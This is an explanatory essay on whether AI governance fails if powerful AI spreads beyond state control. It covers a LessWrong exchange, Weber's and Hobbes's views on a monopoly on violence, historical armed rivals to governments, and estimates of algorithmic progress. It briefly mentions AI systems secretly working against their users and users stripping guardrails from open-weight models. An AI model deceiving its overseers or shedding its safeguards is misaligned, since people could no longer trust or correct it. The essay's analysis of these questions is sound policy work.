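# Does AI governance fail if no one controls who builds powerful AI? The monopoly-on-violence argument and its critics

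## The argument and where it was made

AI governance means the laws, institutions, agreements and company practices that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and what its owners do with it. It includes both a company's own safety policy and a treaty between states. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* (2023) maps the parties who could shape the most advanced systems: AI companies, the suppliers of chips and digital services, universities, governments, the bodies that set technical standards, international organisations and the public. These parties have very different powers, such as a legislature's power to require a licence or a chip supplier's ability to refuse a customer.

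Much of AI governance presupposes that somebody can find the people who build powerful AI and make them comply. In January 2025, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, argued that this may stop being true, and that AI governance would then be "basically worthless". On this view, anyone who can create a powerful AI can soon form a state within a state, an organisation inside a country's borders that enforces its own will and resists the government's. If nobody controls who gets that ability, nobody can enforce the rules.

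### What people need to build powerful AI

Whether a government can control the builders of powerful AI depends on what inputs they need and how easily each can be transferred between owners.

Compute is the hardware and computing operations developers use to train or run AI systems. Training the largest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and manufacturing, shipping, housing and powering those chips leaves traces. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by tracking or restricting access to the chips, or by attaching conditions to that access.

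Algorithms are the design of a model and the procedure for training it. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that the same capability takes less compute. Unlike chips, which sit in a building, algorithms are ideas that engineers take with them when they change jobs.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file containing these numbers and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so that they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can run and modify it. Publication is very hard to reverse. Users can also remove the guardrails that a developer has built into the model's behaviour. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* gives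 this as the first of several reasons why open-weight models are especially difficult to defend against.

The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, together with the companies that build it. A model can drop off the frontier without getting worse, because better ones arrive. So a system that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when it's two years old and free to download.

### The exchange

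In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, asked what AI companies should do if an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading lab arrives by 2027. He argued that, at a minimum, a company must protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly working against its users. He pictured one project or a handful, almost certainly in the United States, protected by the American government and military, with the public denied access to the best models.

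He deliberately assumed very little help from politics, with no major treaties and no bigger legislation in the US or the UK. He listed "sufficiently good international AI governance" only among further things he hoped for but did not discuss.

Several readers criticized that gap in the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*. One wanted a rival plan built around governments. Another pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, and asked how Hobbhahn proposed to stop everybody else from building something unsafe in that time. The longest discussion of the problem seems to have been between two people.

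The first commenter thought that Hobbhahn was badly underestimating open-source AI, or secret projects that start from it. The commenter granted that the big labs had a lead, and that it would probably grow for a while because they were buying compute on a scale that smaller players couldn't reach, but questioned whether it would last once algorithmic innovation accelerated. The commenter argued that an untrustworthy employee could leak the idea behind a more efficient design much more easily than steal a finished model, because stealing the model means getting an enormous file past the company's security, while the idea can simply be explained to a friend.

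The same commenter also worried about models that are already public. If governments one day agreed to forbid large training runs, people would still have copies of the open-weight models released before then. Those models might become dangerous after a little fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for results), and a ban on large new runs would cover neither.

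The argument came with a rough calculation. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, a ratio of about 18 to 1. This design is called a mixture of experts. Meta's Llama 405B, also open-weight, uses all of its 405 billion parameters. If someone turned it into a mixture of experts with DeepSeek's ratio, it would have about 7.4 trillion parameters in total, and whoever did this could perhaps skip the long and costly first stage of training and use only reinforcement learning.

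The commenter wrote "perhaps" and offered no evidence that anybody could stretch a model in this way and get a much more capable one. At one byte per parameter, the model's parameters alone would fill more than seven terabytes of memory. Twenty-four days later, the commenter added a report that Meta was considering restructuring its models along DeepSeek's lines, so the idea wasn't eccentric. But Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and the worry was about people without its resources.

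The second commenter didn't dispute any of this, but replied that in practice one mostly has to hope for a tolerable offence-defence balance, meaning how easily a technology lets attackers do harm compared with how easily that harm can be prevented. The commenter added that one also has to accept somewhat more risk of misalignment, that is, of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended, to keep open-source AI from doing damage. The commenter then described a world in which algorithms dominate AI progress, basically everyone can train a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), nations can't control it, and all this happens soon. The commenter called governance "more or less useless" in such a world and advised mostly disregarding it when deciding what to do.

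The first commenter was about 80% confident that we live in this bad world, but did not want to give up in 80% of cases. The commenter thought it better to find empirical measures of how closely the real world resembles the bad one, and then make different kinds of plans.

The second commenter basically agreed, and considered the crux to be control over who can build powerful AI. Without that control, the commenter argued, governing AI is close to worthless, because powerful systems could soon give rise to "states within a state" that resist any plan imposed on them. A government needs "something close to a monopoly on violence" to survive. (The phrase goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its successful claim to be the only source of legitimate force in its territory.) The commenter also considered algorithmic advances "mostly impossible to control". If better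 algorithms make AIs very powerful very quickly, there is no good way to control who ends up with that power, and breaking the rules is too easy.

The whole argument is a few sentences in a comment thread. The first commenter later moved towards the hope that AI would help people write contracts for inspecting one another. Nobody in the exchange defended the claim about violence or the claim about states within a state at length, so both remain largely untested.

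### The argument in steps

Neither commenter set the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A government needs something close to a monopoly on violence in order to exist and to enforce rules. (The force premise.)
2. Whoever holds powerful AI can soon resist the state. (The rival premise.)
3. AI power depends mainly on algorithms, and nobody can keep algorithms from spreading. (The spread premise.)
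4. Therefore governments cannot choose who will hold powerful AI, and some of the holders will refuse to obey. (From 3.)
5. Therefore governments will face rivals inside their own borders whom they cannot overpower, and they will lose their near-monopoly on violence. (From 2 and 4.)
6. Therefore governments cannot enforce rules, and rules about AI are no exception. (From 1 and 5.)

The conclusion needs all three premises. Without the rival premise, the police could still do their job even if powerful AI were everywhere, just as governments still collect taxes even though anyone can download strong encryption. Without the force premise, a government might be unable to defeat some groups in its country and still pass laws that most people follow.

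Without the spread premise, a government could decide who builds powerful AI, for instance by licensing the few companies that own enough chips. One of those companies might still grow strong enough to defy the government. That is a real danger, but it is different from powerful AI in very many hands, and the phrase "states within a state" covers both without distinguishing them. The government would know where a single company's data centres are, but it would have nobody in particular to inspect if a model had been downloaded anonymously a hundred thousand times. Measures against one danger can also make the other worse, since publishing a model's weights takes power away from the company and gives it to everyone else.

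The argument also relies on unstated assumptions. Step 5 is about relative strength, while the premises are mostly about absolute strength. If a new algorithm leaks to everybody, the army gets it too, and can run it on far more hardware than a militia can. For the militia to hold out, the state's extra compute must give it very little advantage, which is a much stronger claim than that algorithms matter a lot. (Alternatively, attack could be so much easier than defence that even the weaker side can hold off the stronger one, but then the argument depends on the offence-defence balance as well as on algorithms.) The words "soon" and "very quickly" in the second commenter's version also matter, because a government that sees its rivals coming for twenty years can arm itself or change the law.

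Step 4 requires only that a few people refuse to obey. That's easy to accept if very many people have powerful AI, but much less obvious if five companies have it.

The earlier comment, which describes a world with three features, is a weaker argument than it looks. One of those features is that nations can't control who trains a superintelligence. Once that is assumed, it follows almost by definition that governing superintelligence doesn't work. The later comment is the one worth testing because it gives a reason why control would fail and a reason why that failure would matter.

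The argument is also conditional. The second commenter wrote that governance breaks *if* algorithms primarily determine AI power, and the only claim they made unconditionally was that algorithms are next to impossible to contain. The 80% came from the first commenter. Someone could accept the whole inference and still think governance has good prospects if they believe chips matter more than the first commenter supposed.

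Others have also questioned the containment half of the argument. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the opposing view, that basically all frontier algorithmic progress now happens inside labs that no longer publish it, so the gap between them and open models should grow. It replies that this prediction isn't holding up well and that the gap appears to be closing.

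Another participant in the Hobbhahn thread took a middle position and linked to a post on the subject. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments have plenty of power over advanced AI within their own borders, but acknowledges that stopping the spread of software and techniques is much harder. It proposes that the United States and China cooperate to keep similar systems from other states and private groups. A person can therefore find half of the spread premise plausible and still expect governments to stay in charge.

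### Three meanings of "useless"

"Worthless" and "more or less useless" could mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in how bad the news is.

- No government can enforce any rule on anyone.
- Rules bind only those who are willing to follow them.
- Governance cannot prevent a catastrophe.

The second commenter's recommendations don't fit a literal reading of the remark about the monopoly on violence. If a government can't continue to exist without the monopoly, and AI takes the monopoly away, then no government is left to enforce any law, including a licensing scheme for AI. But the commenter recommended shifting effort heavily into technical safety and alignment, investing in making biotechnology less risky, and dropping "all but the most minimal governance/control plans". Even minimal plans would be pointless if no rule could bind anyone. The commenter also warned against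 assuming that the government will succeed in suppressing biological threats from civilians, a warning that would make little sense if there were no government.

The comments make much more sense if they describe rules that bind only the willing. The stated complaint is that people can defect too easily, and defection only makes sense when others are still cooperating. On this reading, a careful company keeps testing its models and reporting the results, and the law still constrains anyone too weak to resist it, but the people the rules were mainly meant for ignore them.

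Whether governance can prevent a catastrophe depends on how much harm one defector can do. If the world can withstand the worst that a lawless AI project could do, voluntary rules plus good defences might be enough. If a single project can kill millions, rules that bind 99% of developers have failed. The second commenter seems to have feared something near the latter, which explains the emphasis on defence. The commenter still hoped that such a world could survive, mainly through safer AI and stronger defences, with governance playing a small part.

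*How do we govern AI well?* distinguishes successful governance, in which mechanisms "actually constrain relevant actors", from security, which people could in principle reach without it. The second commenter's position amounts to giving up on most of the constraint while still working for security.

In the thread, "governance" has a narrower meaning than in the field. The second commenter meant plans for controlling who builds AI and what they do with it. In the field's wider sense, nationwide investment in safer biotechnology also counts as governance, because it usually takes public money and sometimes a regulator. The argument therefore has to support a more modest claim than "AI governance is worthless", namely that once powerful AI depends mainly on ideas anyone can copy, rules aimed at its builders will bind only those who consent to them.

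## How far government depends on a monopoly on violence

Weber's own claim about the monopoly on violence is narrower than the force premise. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that a state can't be defined by its goals, because political bodies have taken on almost every task at one time or another, and no task has always been theirs alone. They all share a means, physical force, so he defined the modern state as a human community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory".

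### What the definition covers

The state *claims* the right to decide who may use force, and Weber wrote that other institutions and individuals may use it only as far as the state permits. A security guard can throw someone out of a shop, and in many places a householder can shoot a burglar, because the law allows it. A state can therefore meet Weber's definition even when civilians are armed. American civilians own more guns than there are Americans, but the United States still meets the definition because American law determines when people may fire them.

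Weber's definition requires the state to claim a monopoly on legitimate violence *successfully* ("mit Erfolg"). A murder doesn't mean the claim has failed, since the police look for the murderer and hardly anyone thinks the murderer had a right to kill. The definition sets no threshold for success, so the LessWrong commenter's "something close to" a monopoly is consistent with it.

*Legitimate* means that people believe the state has a right to use force, whether or not that force is just. Weber listed three grounds for that belief: custom, devotion to a particular leader, and trust in legal rules. A rival can therefore weaken a state without superior force by persuading people that the rival has a better right to give orders.

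*Territory* limits the claim to an area. A government can lose one province and still be the state everywhere else.

Weber added that force is neither the normal means of the state nor its only one. His definition doesn't predict that a government without the monopoly will collapse, and his own history suggests that it need not. A feudal vassal paid for the administration of his district himself and brought his own equipment to war. His lord relied on the vassal's personal loyalty and on being the source of the vassal's title to the land. Weber described this as a lord sharing his rule with an independent aristocracy. Princes later took away these private means of war and administration, until no official owned the money he paid out or the weapons he controlled.

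Governments therefore existed before the monopoly on violence did. A *modern state* needs this monopoly by definition, but the claim that a *government* can't survive without it needs separate support.

### Hobbes's reason for a single enforcer

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), comes closest to supplying it. He began by observing that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by teaming up with others. If two people want the same thing and nobody protects either of them, each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes called this condition war even when nobody is fighting, because everyone knows a fight could start at any time. In such a condition, few people will plant a field, since someone else may take the harvest.

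Without a common power to enforce them, promises don't help, because nothing makes the other side keep its part of a bargain once you have kept yours. A power that punishes cheats removes this problem, and it mainly helps honest people by letting them keep their word without being exploited.

Hobbes wanted only one such power because he thought that two would give conflicting orders and end in civil war. His examples of divided power include the barons who rebelled against King John with French help, Julius Caesar's personal hold over his army, and any town rich enough to raise its own army. He also distrusted corporations, which in 1651 he called lesser commonwealths inside a greater one and compared to worms in a man's intestines. Jessen points out in *The State of the Company* that Hobbes saw a strong structural similarity between the commonwealth and the associations within it, so he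 had to be very clear about how they relate.

But Hobbes went too far in counting it as a disease when one body raises taxes, another commands the army and a third has to consent to the laws. Many stable countries now work roughly like that, and splitting authority over one army has turned out to be much safer than having two armies.

Hobbes also conceded that kings live without any power above them, with their guns pointed at one another, and that this doesn't produce the misery he expected among individuals, because each king protects the work of his own subjects. This makes it harder to use Hobbes to show that nothing can be governed without a single enforcer. A few armed powers that keep order at home can apparently live side by side, though with occasional wars.

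### How force supports a rule

Most people who obey a law never experience the force that backs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, begins with the humourist P. J. O'Rourke's account of taxes: if you don't pay, you get a fine; if you don't pay the fine, you go to jail; if you try to escape, someone shoots you. The threat of lethal force is real, but it applies only after a series of lesser penalties.

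To enforce a rule, somebody has to notice that it was broken (detection) and work out who broke it (attribution). Officials then have to impose a penalty (sanction). If this happens often enough, people come to expect it, and most of them comply without officials having to act.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and the fine is $100 million. Inspectors notice half of such omissions, can prove who was responsible in four cases out of five, and collect the fine in half of those. The expected penalty is

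0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 million = $20 million,

so skipping the test doesn't pay. If inspectors notice only one omission in ten, the expected penalty falls to $4 million, and now it does pay. The police are exactly as strong as before. A rule can fail because nobody sees the offence, and more guns won't fix that.

People also obey out of habit or because they think the rule is right, and Weber mentions hope of reward alongside fear. Governments therefore need even less enforcement. But limited enforcement is enough only while few people break the rules. A tax office that can prosecute a thousand cheats a year can't prosecute a million, and once people realise this, they no longer expect to be punished. If powerful AI ends up in very many hands, a government could face more violators than it can handle, even if it could defeat any one of them.

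An organised rival makes enforcement fail at a different step, when the state tries to punish the offender. The state can punish one person by sending twenty officers, because it only needs more force than that person can muster on the day. To punish an organisation with its own army, it may have to win a war. In the calculation above, the chance of collecting the fine drops to nearly zero, so raising the fine adds little to the expected penalty. Even a rival weaker than the state can have this effect if it makes enforcing a rule more harmful to the state than leaving it unenforced.

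Hobbes wrote that no fixed number of people is enough for security. The number needed depends on the enemy they fear, and they have enough when that enemy sees no advantage clear enough to tempt him to attack. By that standard, a government could keep every soldier it has and still lose its security because someone else got stronger.

### Governments that lasted beside armed bodies

The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Two centuries later the Company ruled much of India, with its own courts and tax collectors and an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament could still control much of what the Company did. When the Company came close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 gained some control over how it ruled Bengal. In 1784 Parliament set up a board to supervise the Company's political business and, in the same act, condemned further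 conquest in India. The Company's governors went on to conquer large territories anyway, partly because letters from London took months to reach them.

After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament simply took the territories and the army away. The Company, which had one of the largest armies in the world, answered with a petition drafted by John Stuart Mill. Its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, where Parliament's monopoly on force was intact. (That also makes it an imperfect example of a state within a state, because the army was on another continent.)

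Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia party and militia, is a much better example of one. The 1989 agreement that ended Lebanon's civil war called for the militias to disarm, but Hezbollah kept its weapons. For decades afterwards, the government still collected taxes, ran courts and issued passports, and Hezbollah members sat in parliament. But the government did not control whether the country went to war. In 2006, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid without asking the cabinet, and a month of war followed.

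The government couldn't control Hezbollah's military assets either. In May 2008 the cabinet declared the group's private telephone network illegal. Hezbollah and its allies seized much of west Beirut within days, and the cabinet withdrew the decision. But in August 2025, after another war with Israel had badly weakened the group, the cabinet told the army to draw up a plan to bring all weapons under state control.

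In many of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, drug gangs or militias decide who may sell cooking gas, settle quarrels and punish thieves. Residents still vote, send their children to public schools and receive federal benefits. The police can fight their way into almost any of these neighbourhoods, but they don't stay, so residents who report a gang member don't expect the state to protect them afterwards.

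Political scientists call such places areas of limited statehood. Thomas Risse, who led a long research programme on them in Berlin, uses the term where central authorities can't enforce their decisions or don't control the means of violence. The limits may apply to one region or policy field while the state functions normally elsewhere. Risse and his colleagues found that aid agencies, companies and local leaders often provide health care or even some security in these areas, sometimes with the government and sometimes instead of it.

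With Tanja Börzel, Risse also asked what makes companies cooperate when the local state can't credibly threaten to regulate them. They looked for substitutes for that threat, such as pressure from foreign governments. Foreign pressure still depends on a working state somewhere, so it would help little if every state faced the same rivals at once.

### Rules without a central enforcer

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, studied people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Many economists expected such people to ruin the resource unless a government took it over or somebody owned it privately. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* summarises her findings: communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan, the Philippines and elsewhere kept up their own rules, some for centuries, though many others failed.

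Farmers in eastern Spain have managed shared water for nearly a thousand years. Each canal has an association that divides the water and watches its members. The water court of Valencia sits above the associations and has met every Thursday outside the cathedral for at least five centuries.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed what the lasting arrangements had in common. Members know who belongs and what they share. The rules suit local conditions, and the people who live under them can help change them. Users monitor one another, or the monitors answer to them. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and disputes can be settled at little expense. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise, and large systems group small units into bigger ones, as in Valencia. Ostrom stopped short of calling these features strictly necessary.

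Her work disproves any claim that rules need a central enforcer to detect and punish every breach. It is weaker evidence about life without a state, because the Valencian farmers lived under kings and later under Spanish governments.

Developers of powerful AI also fit the conditions badly. A fisherman who takes too much reduces his own future catch, but a developer who releases a dangerous model may earn money from it while strangers bear most of the harm. A farmer waiting for his turn at the canal can see his neighbour stealing water, but one AI company can't see what another is training. Small penalties for a first offence make sense only if the community can survive that offence, and it might not survive the release of a dangerous model.

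The Cosmos Institute wants professional bodies to govern AI within their own fields, for instance oncologists in cancer medicine. But it thinks securing the most advanced models' weights and limiting dangerous capabilities require states or agreements between them. One reader objected that professionals aren't like Ostrom's fishermen either, since a taxi driver may call self-driving cars unsafe when his real worry is losing his job.

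### Few sources, and predictable ones

Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, defends the monopoly on different grounds from Hobbes. He thinks lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. To do that, they need a short list of sources, which he gives as country, state, county and city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. The laws may be terrible, but a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest is still better off knowing that paying will keep the soldiers away.

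On this account, people are worse off well before the government loses a battle, because every new body that can use force adds another set of rules for them to learn. Some of these bodies won't have rules that people can learn.

Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superhuman AI, backed as a last resort by conventional air strikes on an illegal data centre. He says that individual violence couldn't achieve this, because researchers and companies are replaceable and a ban has to hold everywhere. The great powers would enforce the ban together, without a world government, and would announce clearly in advance what they would do. He points to the decades in which states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny, and he calls lawful force "oligopolized". So one of the strongest advocates of enforced AI rules wants a few coordinated enforcers, which is less than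 the force premise requires.

The first commenter under the essay accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that this is the same as the distinction between states and everyone else. In the English Civil War, the commenter argues, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, regardless of its standing as part of the state. The commenter adds that a state can set out to destroy the trust that would let people organise without it, and that its violence then becomes capricious because it doesn't want to answer to anyone. The commenter sees milder versions of this wherever governments routinely make exceptions to their own rules, such as when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

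This is a good objection to treating "state" and "predictable" as synonyms, since a government with a perfect monopoly on violence can still arrest people at random. But it doesn't show that many independent armed groups would be easier to predict, and Parliament itself soon became the government. The objection does mean that the case for helping a government defeat all its rivals depends on what restrains the government afterwards.

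### Hammond's technological balance

Samuel Hammond thinks AI may upset the conditions that allow governments to be both strong and restrained. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he argues that individual rights and the rule of law developed alongside strong central governments, and that both depended on technology, starting with the printing press. He calls liberal democracy the by-product of a "contingent technological equilibrium" and says AI will almost certainly change it.

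The mechanism he has in mind depends mostly on how hard it is to monitor people. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 and found that it grew as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials. AI could have a similar effect, and in the chain described above it would make detection much easier.

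Hammond nevertheless expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society. He thinks private organisations will adopt AI faster, and constitutions will keep governments from using some of it. He imagines an almost perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would stop an American court from making a defendant take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job applicant. Governments that feel threatened will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian way.

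The railway study supports the claim that monitoring technology changes what governments can do. It doesn't show who will gain more from AI, and Hammond gives reasons for his forecast but no measurements. His argument is also about *liberal* government. He says China's leaders responded to the internet revolts of the Arab Spring by investing more in surveillance, and that this worked. A state threatened by AI might keep its monopoly on violence but stop being liberal, which is a different failure from the one in the LessWrong thread.

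He compares Switzerland with Afghanistan. Switzerland gives its 26 cantons much autonomy and is among the best-governed countries in the world. Afghanistan's weak central state gave the Taliban an opening to provide order. Having many centres of authority is fine if they accept common rules about force.

### Which version of the premise survives

The force premise is false if it means that a government stops existing, or can enforce nothing, once someone else has an army. Medieval kings governed alongside vassals who had their own armies, and Lebanon's government ran tax offices while Hezbollah had its own armed force. The formal argument set out earlier depends on this strong version of the premise, because it infers from the loss of a near-monopoly that governments can't enforce rules in general.

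A weaker version of the claim is defensible. A government can't enforce a rule on an organisation when it can neither overpower that organisation nor withhold something it needs. Most laws would still be enforceable, but this is a problem for AI governance because armed rivals resist hardest when a rule threatens the source of their power. In 2008, Lebanon's cabinet could do many things, but it couldn't shut down Hezbollah's telephone network. For an AI developer strong enough to resist the state, the equivalent would be a rule about its models and data centres, which are what AI governance is supposed to control.

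The modest conclusion, that rules aimed at the builders of powerful AI would bind only those who consent, therefore doesn't require the strong version. It does require the builders to be beyond both the government's force and its other forms of pressure. The East India Company was beyond the government's force in India, but Parliament could still put pressure on it in London because the Company depended on Parliament for its charter and, when it was in trouble, for a loan. An AI company that needs chips, electricity and customers from the country around it would be in a similar position, however capable its models are.

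## Whether better algorithms put powerful AI within everyone's reach

A government can put pressure on an AI developer as long as the developer needs a large data centre. If algorithms improve enough, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today might take 10 chips in a few years, and the government would have to look for it in places as small as a garage. The spread premise is the stronger claim that AI power depends mainly on algorithms and that nobody can keep them from spreading.

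### How a fixed capability gets cheaper

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such drops in cost to better algorithms and to chips that deliver more operations per dollar.

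Researchers combine a developer's hardware and methods into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method gets out of 100 chips what used to take 300, efficiency has tripled, and the 100 chips count as 300. Now take a capability that needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and suppose that efficiency grows by a factor g every year. After t years efficiency is g^t times higher, so the physical compute needed is g^t times lower:

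C(t) = C(0) / g^t.

A thousandfold fall, from 10,000 chips to 10, therefore takes ln 1000 / ln g years. That is 6.3 years if g is 3, 3.9 years if g is 6, 2.5 years if g is 16 and 1.7 years if g is 60. Researchers have published each of these values of g. The cost in dollars falls slightly faster because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at about 1.3× a year, which would shorten the 6.3 years to 5.1.

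### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They started from a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. They then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more each year, and looked for the growth rate that best fitted models' results from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

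Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Its author, who worked on the 2024 paper, criticizes that paper for assuming that every lab had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

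Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and modelled each one's score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and k for how much extra compute helps. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was k = 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

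The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which Llama models are used. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, while the full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The calculation included only twelve Llama models.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability, Scher found the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a trend line through them. The median trend was a 16× fall per year in the compute needed to reach a score. An average weighted towards the scores he trusted most gave about 60×.

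The individual lines ran from 2× a year to about 30,000×, and nobody thinks methods improved 30,000-fold in a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed two models whose makers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16× while the average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others, including that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Their forecasts were still surprisingly close. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match the capability of one recent DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold over the next year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

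| Estimate | Yearly gain g | Years to a thousandfold fall | Range given for g | Years at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 6.3 | 1.5× to 64× | 17 to 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3.9 | 1× to 50× | never to 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 3.0 | 2× to 50× | 10 to 1.8 |
| MIRI, median line | 16× | 2.5 | none | |
| MIRI, overall view | 20× | 2.3 | 2× to 200× | 10 to 1.3 |
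| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.7 | none | |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measured *catch-up*, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Matching a model is easier than building the first one, because the follower knows it can be done and can often learn from the leader's model. Other researchers estimate how far improved methods advance the frontier, and many of their figures are lower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, gives 2× to 6× a year. Catch-up is the right measure for the spread premise, so the higher figures are more relevant to it, though less reliable.

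A model that takes little compute to train can still take a lot to run. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it needed more compute to run because it generates long reasoning before answering. A group with ten chips might be able to train such a model but run only a few copies.

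### Why the leaders stay ahead

A published algorithm is also available to the company with the most chips. Suppose a leading lab has a thousand times as much compute as an outsider, and both adopt every improvement. Their effective compute then grows by the same factor each year, so the lab still has a thousand times as much, whether that factor is 3 or 60.

The outsider gains the lab's old capability. At g = 3, the outsider can match today's best model in 6.3 years, but by then the lab's effective compute has also grown a thousandfold, even if it buys no new chips. Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a fixed capability the access effect, and the rising capability at a fixed budget the performance effect. The spread premise accounts only for the access effect.

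The leading labs are also buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. At that rate, the compute gap between a leading lab and an outsider with a fixed budget widens fivefold every year. This growth may not last. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

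Tasks with what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling are an important exception. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer lab can hardly do better. If a harmful task has a ceiling like this, the leader loses its advantage at that task once everyone else reaches the ceiling. Some dangerous tools may never have needed a big data centre. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

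So the leaders' head start is reassuring about contests of strength, such as an army against a militia, where each side's AI has to beat the other's, but much less so about harms that require only a certain absolute level of skill.

### Whether small developers get the same benefit

The calculation above assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that it often doesn't. They trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

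They extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers had cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size better against the amount of training text also helped mainly at large scale. The other refinements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10×. They estimated a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023 for developers near the frontier. Someone training models with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, would have gained only about 20× over roughly the same period, less than from better hardware.

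This is a problem for the spread premise, because it suggests that the richest developers gain the most from a new algorithm. It also suggests that g may shrink as a capability gets cheaper, because each new method applies to a smaller training run than the last and so would save less.

But the evidence is limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

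Large computers also seem to help researchers find better methods. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Ideas can also fail in small experiments and work in large ones, so a researcher with ten chips might discard a method as important as the transformer. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the past decade's clever inventions wouldn't have happened without cheaper compute, because they took a great deal of trial and error that published papers leave out.

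But a lab has to pay for the big experiments only once. After that, an employee who leaves can tell a new employer which idea worked.

### How methods and models get out

Labs used to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that year that frontier advances now spread mainly when employees change companies or when someone else has the same idea.

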